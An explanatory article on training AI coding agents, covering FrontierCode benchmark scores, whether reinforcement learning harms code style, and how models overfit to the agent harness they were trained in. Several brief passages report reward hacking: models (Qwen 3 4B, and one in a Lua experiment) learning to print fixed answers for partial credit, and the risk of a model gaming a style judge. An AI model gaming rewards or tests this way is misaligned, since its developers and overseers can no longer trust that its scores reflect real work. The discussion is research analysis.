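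For the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Anthropic reports both a score and a pass rate, which is the share of patches that cleared every blocker. Fable 5 had a pass rate of 48.8% and a score of 46.3%. Failed patches score zero, so its successful patches earned an average of 95% of the available points (46.3 / 48.8). The figure is 92% for Opus 4.8 and 90% for GPT-5.5. Nearly all the lost points therefore came from blockers, which Anthropic describes as mainly hidden tests of behaviour. FrontierCode scores mostly measure correctness, with some conventions included, and do not grade style separately.

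The October version has 43% more blockers and larger tasks. These are some of the scores in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026):

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost far less than the other three. Part of the drop may come from conventions, since the new criteria put more weight on requirements the prompt doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. But the reference solutions also change 89% more lines on average, and the published scores don't separate these causes.

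The maintainers' standard is also stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. Together with the 68% approval rate for human patches in METR's study, this suggests that models fail to meet a standard that human contributors often miss too.

### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

There is little evidence that reinforcement learning causes these habits, though rewarding models for passing tests could encourage them, because tests ignore so much of what maintainers care about. Twist and colleagues suggest that the preference for Python and popular libraries could come from public code, the mix of languages in the training data or later training, but they didn't test these explanations. Some of the models they studied date from 2023, before training on test results became common for large models, so a preference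 for Python can probably arise without it. Such training could still strengthen the preference if it used mainly Python tasks.

Training a model to imitate examples can also damage its style, even without reinforcement learning. This happened when Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Racket programs translated from Python.

A comparison of one model before and after reinforcement learning would be more direct. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) comes closest. Cognition trained SWE-2 from the open model Kimi K3, with the reward

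R = S − λC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets the penalty for cost at each level of reasoning effort. The score on FrontierCode 1.1 rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. On version 2.0, which Cognition released after SWE-2, the trained model was also about six points ahead of K3, so the gain wasn't limited to the older tasks.

This counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning must make code less acceptable to maintainers. Better correctness alone could raise the score by six points, so the result doesn't show that SWE-2's style improved. K3 had also been through extensive reinforcement learning before Cognition began, so the starting model would already have any bad habits from that stage. Success on the training tasks may also have depended on more than tests, since Cognition added extra instructions to them.

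The cost penalty may also discourage the model from looking through a project for existing helpers, because searching costs money and cost is the only difference in reward between attempts when all of them succeed. SWE-2 searches less than its predecessor, SWE-1.7. At medium effort, the median number of steps before the first substantial edit was 48 for SWE-1.7 and only 18 for SWE-2, yet SWE-2 scored higher on FrontierCode. However, the two models started from different base models, so a stronger base may have made up for the shorter search.

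METR's results suggest that developers train their models differently. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came from companies that use reinforcement learning, but the quality of the models' code differed considerably. The companies haven't published enough about the rewards they use in training to explain why.

An agent that follows a project's conventions may be obeying its system prompt rather than showing a habit from training. Amplifying's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* reproduces an instruction from Claude Code's system prompt to "mimic code style" and use existing libraries and utilities.

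Developers could reward style directly, using checks like FrontierCode's. Formatting commands and limits on patch size give the same result every time and would be easy to add to a verifier. Judging whether a model should have reused a helper requires another language model or a person, and the trained model may learn whatever raises the judge's score, much as Qwen 3 4B learned to collect partial credit by printing a fixed answer. GPT-5.5's two taste scores also show how much such a judgement can vary with the setup.

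To test the claim, researchers would need copies of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning, run in the same harness with the same instructions. They would compare only passing patches on tasks that both copies solve, and have maintainers grade naming, structure and the reuse of helpers without knowing which copy wrote each patch. A third copy, rewarded for style as well as passing tests, would show whether changing the reward corrects the habits. If the copy rewarded only for passing tests duplicated more helpers than the copy saved before reinforcement learning, the reward would be a likely cause. If both duplicated them equally often, it would make more sense to investigate pretraining or fine-tuning.

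## A different agent harness from the one used in training

A harness can apply a model's edit to a project only if it can parse the model's request. Developers often train a model in one harness, and their customers run it in another with different tools, prompts and rules.

### One edit in two formats

Suppose a shop raises its discount from 10 to 15, so a model has to change one line of `orders.py`. Some harnesses have a search-and-replace tool, which takes the old text and the new:

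```json
{
  "tool": "edit_file",
  "path": "orders.py",
  "old_text": "total += price - 10",
  "new_text": "total += price - 15"
}
```

The version of this tool in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changes the file only if the old text occurs exactly once. The `apply_patch` tool from OpenAI expects a patch instead:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: orders.py
@@
-            total += price - 10
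+            total += price - 15
*** End Patch
```

A minimal harness may have no editing tool, in which case the model makes the change with a shell command such as `sed`. The resulting file is the same whichever method the model uses.

When the reward is based on tests, an attempt passes only if the harness can parse the edit, so GRPO reinforces the tool format, including the line that opens a patch, along with the correct change. In a harness that expects search-and-replace calls, a patch in the trained format produces an error message and leaves the file unchanged.

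OpenAI makes use of such learned habits. Its documentation says developers don't have to describe the input format of `apply_patch` because the model already knows it. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI advises companies with their own harnesses to adopt the tool, which it calls "a major lever" for performance. It also tells them not to ask the model for an upfront plan or status updates, because such requests can make it stop before the work is finished. This advice suggests that the model is used to a particular way of working as well as a particular input format.

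### Three forms of overfitting

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes three ways in which a model can overfit to its training harness:

| Form | What the model relies on | What happens in another harness |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One way of writing tool calls | The harness fails to read more of its calls |
| Context structure | The order in which the harness presents earlier steps | The model behaves worse when the order changes |
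| Control flow | The harness's cues to reflect or stop | The model fails to plan without them |

Kuaishou responded by varying the harness during training. It changed the tools' names, the form of their arguments and the layout of their output, but not what the tools did. It ran reinforcement learning in mini-swe-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line, and in elaborate harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenHands. The elaborate harnesses often shorten or summarise earlier steps, so Kuaishou also trained the model to work from incomplete records. It added faults such as missing software and cut-off output to teach the model to keep investigating when something goes wrong.

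The report gives no measurements of the three forms of overfitting. Its main comparison with other models uses Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so it doesn't show how well the approach works in an unfamiliar harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) similarly attributes its model's steady performance across harnesses to varied tool formats in training, but this steadiness could have other causes.

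### Fine-tuned models in four harnesses

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) measured how much scores change between harnesses. They compared four fine-tuned models with the general models they were built from. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved. OpenCode is an open-source command-line agent.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
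|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no further training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

One starting model's best and worst scores differ by 21 points, and the other's by 14. For the fine-tuned models, the difference is 28 to 44 points. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the larger differences by teaching the models the conventions of their training harness.

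SWE-Lego's result in OpenCode is the clearest example. Its developers trained it on recordings from OpenHands, and OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. A small program that translated the calls might recover much of the lost score without retraining.

The other results are less clear, because gaps measured in points tend to grow as scores rise. Before further training, Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, whereas SERA scored 51% lower. By that measure, fine-tuning made SERA less dependent on the harness. The fine-tuned models also beat their starting models in 15 of 16 comparisons, so most kept at least some of their gains in other harnesses. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from published reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests themselves, which may account for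 part of the drop.

Nebius, another model trained on OpenHands recordings, improved on its starting model by 24.5 points in OpenHands, but only by 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. Nex-N1 was trained on recordings in several formats, yet it still did much worse in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent than in the other two harnesses.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model themselves on recordings of 576 successful Claude Code runs. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, though the last gain is too small to distinguish from chance with 500 issues. They attribute the differences between harnesses largely to planning habits, because giving the starting model a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its score in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8%. That experiment shows that a good plan helps, but not that a mismatch in planning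 habits causes the smaller gains in other harnesses.

Thangarajah and colleagues used only SFT in their own training. Reinforcement learning may make a model less dependent on the harness it was trained in. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared the two methods on machine learning tasks. In one unfamiliar harness, a 30-billion-parameter model trained by SFT produced a valid submission for 17.7% of tasks, compared with 83.9% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. A valid submission is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it.

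*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) also found that SFT lowered performance with tool formats outside the training data, while reinforcement learning didn't. However, neither method improved performance with kinds of format change absent from training. Reinforcement learning helped only with new combinations of familiar changes.

### Separate training in three harnesses

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three harnesses, OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode. Each run used the same 2,699 tasks and starting model. The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified. Its last column covers a version of KAT-Coder-V2.5 that Kuaishou built from the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

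| Harness | Qwen3.5, before and after training in that harness | Qwen3.6 and the KAT-Coder model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0 → 70.4 | 67.4 → 67.0 |
| Claude Code | 62.4 → 68.2 | 63.4 → 66.8 |
| OpenCode | 57.2 → 66.6 | 60.6 → 64.8 |

All three runs improved the model, but the reported gains are slightly overstated because Du and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training and reported the highest score. In OpenHands, the model scored 68.6% on the last of 26 tests, compared with the reported 70.4%.

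No model was tested in a harness other than the one it was trained in. For example, the model trained in OpenHands was not tested in Claude Code. The three gains therefore show that the training method works in each harness, but not how much of the improvement would remain if a model were used in a different one.

Some of the habits the model learned while training in OpenHands should be useful in any harness. The share of attempts in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. But the harness also affected how the model learned to work. Its average response grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens in OpenHands and only from 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code.

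The KAT-Coder results are the paper's only evidence about a model trained elsewhere. That model gained 3.4 points in Claude Code and lost 0.4 in OpenHands. Du and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause, but they consider the pattern consistent with gains that depend on the harness.

Overfitting is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the model didn't improve in OpenHands, which Kuaishou lists among its training harnesses, and gained most in OpenCode, which Kuaishou doesn't name. Chance could also explain the difference between the gains in Claude Code and OpenHands, which is 3.8 points with a standard error of about 4.2 if the test results are independent.

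### From a minimal harness to unfamiliar ones

The strongest evidence for transfer between harnesses comes from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, who trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks in a harness that closely resembled mini-swe-agent. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to change an existing project. In the other 700, it had to produce something by working at a command line, and the graders inspected the final state of the system.

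The reward gives partial credit for the requested work but none if the model breaks anything that already worked:

reward = 0 if any test of existing behaviour fails

reward = requested checks passed / all requested checks, otherwise

Suppose the task is to add discount codes to the shop, and eight hidden checks cover them. A patch that passes six of the checks and breaks nothing else scores 0.75, but one that passes all eight and breaks refunds scores 0. The command-line tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their score depends only on the fraction of checks passed.

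Partial credit also lets GRPO-style training compare attempts when none in a group fully succeeds. In Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' Lua experiment, partial credit had encouraged the model to write programs that printed fixed answers. Surge's model couldn't see the checks for the requested behaviour, so it had no expected answers to copy, and it received no credit for code that merely ran.

Of the six outside benchmarks on which the model improved, only the last two in the table used harnesses that were absent from this training run:

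| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-swe-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
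| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The Terminal-Bench sets contain difficult command-line work, such as system administration and scientific computing. In SWE-Marathon, the agent must build complete systems, which can take many hours. The 20-point gain there means the model solved five of 20 tasks after training, up from one before.

Every score for the trained model comes from a single run. Mehta and colleagues ran the original model themselves on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench 2.1, where they used a public score of 67.4%, averaged over three runs in the same harness. A second tester had reported a similar score of 67.0%, but Surge's own setup might have produced a different one. On DeepSWE, Surge's run of the original model scored 26.5%, 4.5 points below the public result.

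A rough calculation that combines the two benchmarks with unfamiliar harnesses, using the statistical test that the researchers applied to their full set, suggests that a gain this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. If Surge's setup had scored 4.5 points above the public Terminal-Bench figure, the Terminal-Bench gain would fall to about 10 points and the probability would rise to about 3%. The improvement in unfamiliar harnesses is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

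Surge AI also sells training tasks to AI developers, so it benefits from evidence that a small set of them produces broad gains. However, it fixed its choice of final model in advance and does not report trying any other benchmarks and leaving them out. An independent replication would be more convincing, especially with more long tasks than the 20 in SWE-Marathon.

Each benchmark used only one harness, so even an exact repetition wouldn't show how much of the gain is lost when the harness changes. Running Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both mini-swe-agent and Terminus 2, before and after training, would measure that directly. It's also unclear whether Terminus 2 and Claude Code were new to the model, since its developer, Moonshot AI, may have used them before Surge's training began.

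Examples from Mehta and colleagues suggest why the gains could carry over. One task listed 20 requirements, and the original model lost track of a detail in the 18th, so it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. In Claude Code, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing tool to test it against. It first wrote a compressor, then checked that its decompressor recovered the original files. Checking requirements and creating test data don't depend on how a harness formats an edit. But the researchers chose these examples from tasks that the model newly solved, so the examples don't show how often it worked this way.

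### Is a minimal harness better for training?

Training in a minimal harness such as mini-swe-agent teaches a model to work at the command line. Those skills are useful almost everywhere because most coding harnesses let the model run shell commands, whereas a model used to a special editing tool may have to work without it in another harness. However, mini-swe-agent doesn't summarise earlier steps, so a model trained only there gets no practice at continuing from a summary, which many elaborate harnesses require in long sessions.

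Surge's experiment can't settle the question because it had no second model trained in an elaborate harness. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* trained one model in mini-swe-agent and another in OpenHands. The OpenHands model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (51.4% against 47.8%) and Multilingual (33.3% against 24.7%), and about the same on SWE-bench Pro. But each model was tested in the harness it was trained in, so neither had to adapt to a different one, and the OpenHands model's higher scores may come from OpenHands' tools.

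Experiments with general office and research tasks suggest that variety matters more than simplicity. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divided a harness into five parts: the instructions, the tools, the feedback, the handling of earlier steps and the order of work. Three versions of each part give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained models in 18 of these, chosen so that each pair of versions from two different parts appeared exactly twice.

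They then tested the models in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code. These are average scores over three benchmarks, calculated from the published results for GRPO:

| Training | 4B model, new combinations | 4B model, Claude Code | 30B model, new combinations | 30B model, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| One simple harness | 31.1 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 35.4 |
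| 18 simple harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 |

Training in one simple harness improved results in Claude Code, though less than in harnesses built from the same parts as the training harness. Training in a variety of harnesses added another six to nine points in Claude Code. Bai and colleagues also report that this varied training beat training only in OpenClaw, an elaborate open-source agent for general tasks. The two kinds of training differ in both the complexity and the number of harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show that a single simple harness is better than a single elaborate one.

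*OpenForgeRL* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A model trained in one harness, ZeroClaw, gained 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. A model trained in all three gained 9.5 and 20.3 points, respectively. However, the second model's larger gains partly reflect direct practice in OpenClaw and Codex. Such practice may be what a developer needs if they know which harnesses their customers use.

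Training on several harnesses helped much less in the most controlled coding experiment. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on stored attempts from four harnesses, comparing rewards either within each harness or across all four. The two methods raised SWE-bench Verified scores by an average of 0.48 and 0.77 points in the training harnesses, and neither clearly raised them in a fifth. The average score ranged from 2.1% in one harness to 9.3% in another, so the choice of harness affected scores far more than the training did.

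The model was weak, and most of the training reused old attempts, whereas normal GRPO keeps generating new ones. The model improved little in the training harnesses, so there was little gain to carry over to other harnesses. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that varied training wouldn't help stronger models. *Harness-S* (2026) also trained a small model in several related harnesses. That model kept its advantage in Claude Code and OpenClaw, although it scored lower there than in its main training harness.

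A direct test for coding would train three copies of one model on the same tasks: one in mini-swe-agent, one in Claude Code and one in a mixture of other harnesses. All three would then attempt the same new tasks in OpenCode. If the first copy did better than the second, that would favor training in a minimal harness. If the third did best, developers would have a reason to do the extra work of supporting several harnesses.

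### Training the model and harness as a pair

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* instead fits the harness to the model. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, starts with Qwen3.5-9B in mini-swe-agent. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the training attempts for recurring problems and writes new tools or automatic reminders to address them.

The model ran fewer tests as training went on, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the tool that prepares a patch so that it also ran related tests, and added a message reporting any failures.

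The researchers compared each proposal with the current harness on 46 tasks, with four attempts per task. They kept a proposal only if it raised the share of attempts that passed, the share that training could use, or both, without lowering either. Training could not use groups where every attempt passed or every attempt failed. After two passes through the training tasks, the harness had eight added tools and five kinds of automatic message.

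A third model also wrote short explanations of repair strategies for use during training. To separate their effect from that of the tools, the researchers trained another copy with similar explanations in the original harness. These are the resolved rates, without any explanations during the tests:

| Training | Harness in the test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
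| GRPO | Original | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| GRPO with explanations | Original | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| GRPO with explanations | Adapted | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HarnessAdapt-RL | Original | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| HarnessAdapt-RL | Adapted | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |

Every training task came from a Python project, yet plain GRPO also raised the score on Multilingual, which contains no Python issues.

The paired model and harness did best on all three benchmarks, but the model scored 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points lower in the original harness. Its scores there were almost the same as those of the copy trained with explanations alone. Training with the adapted tools therefore did not visibly hurt the model's performance in the original harness, but it hardly improved it either.

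The tools also helped the copy that had not been trained with them, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Better tools explain part of the pair's advantage, and training with them explains another part. Averaged over all the tasks, the model trained with the tools gained 2.5 points more from them than the other copy (95% interval 1.0 to 4.2). The interval covers variation between tasks but not between training runs, and the researchers trained each version only once.

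HarnessAdapt-RL gives up portability. A company that can install the adapted harness gets the model's full score, but a programmer who prefers Claude Code or OpenCode gets the model without the tools it was trained with. The researchers didn't test the model in either program. The adapted tools are ordinary code, so a developer could add them to another harness, but would have to maintain them and check that they didn't conflict with its existing tools.
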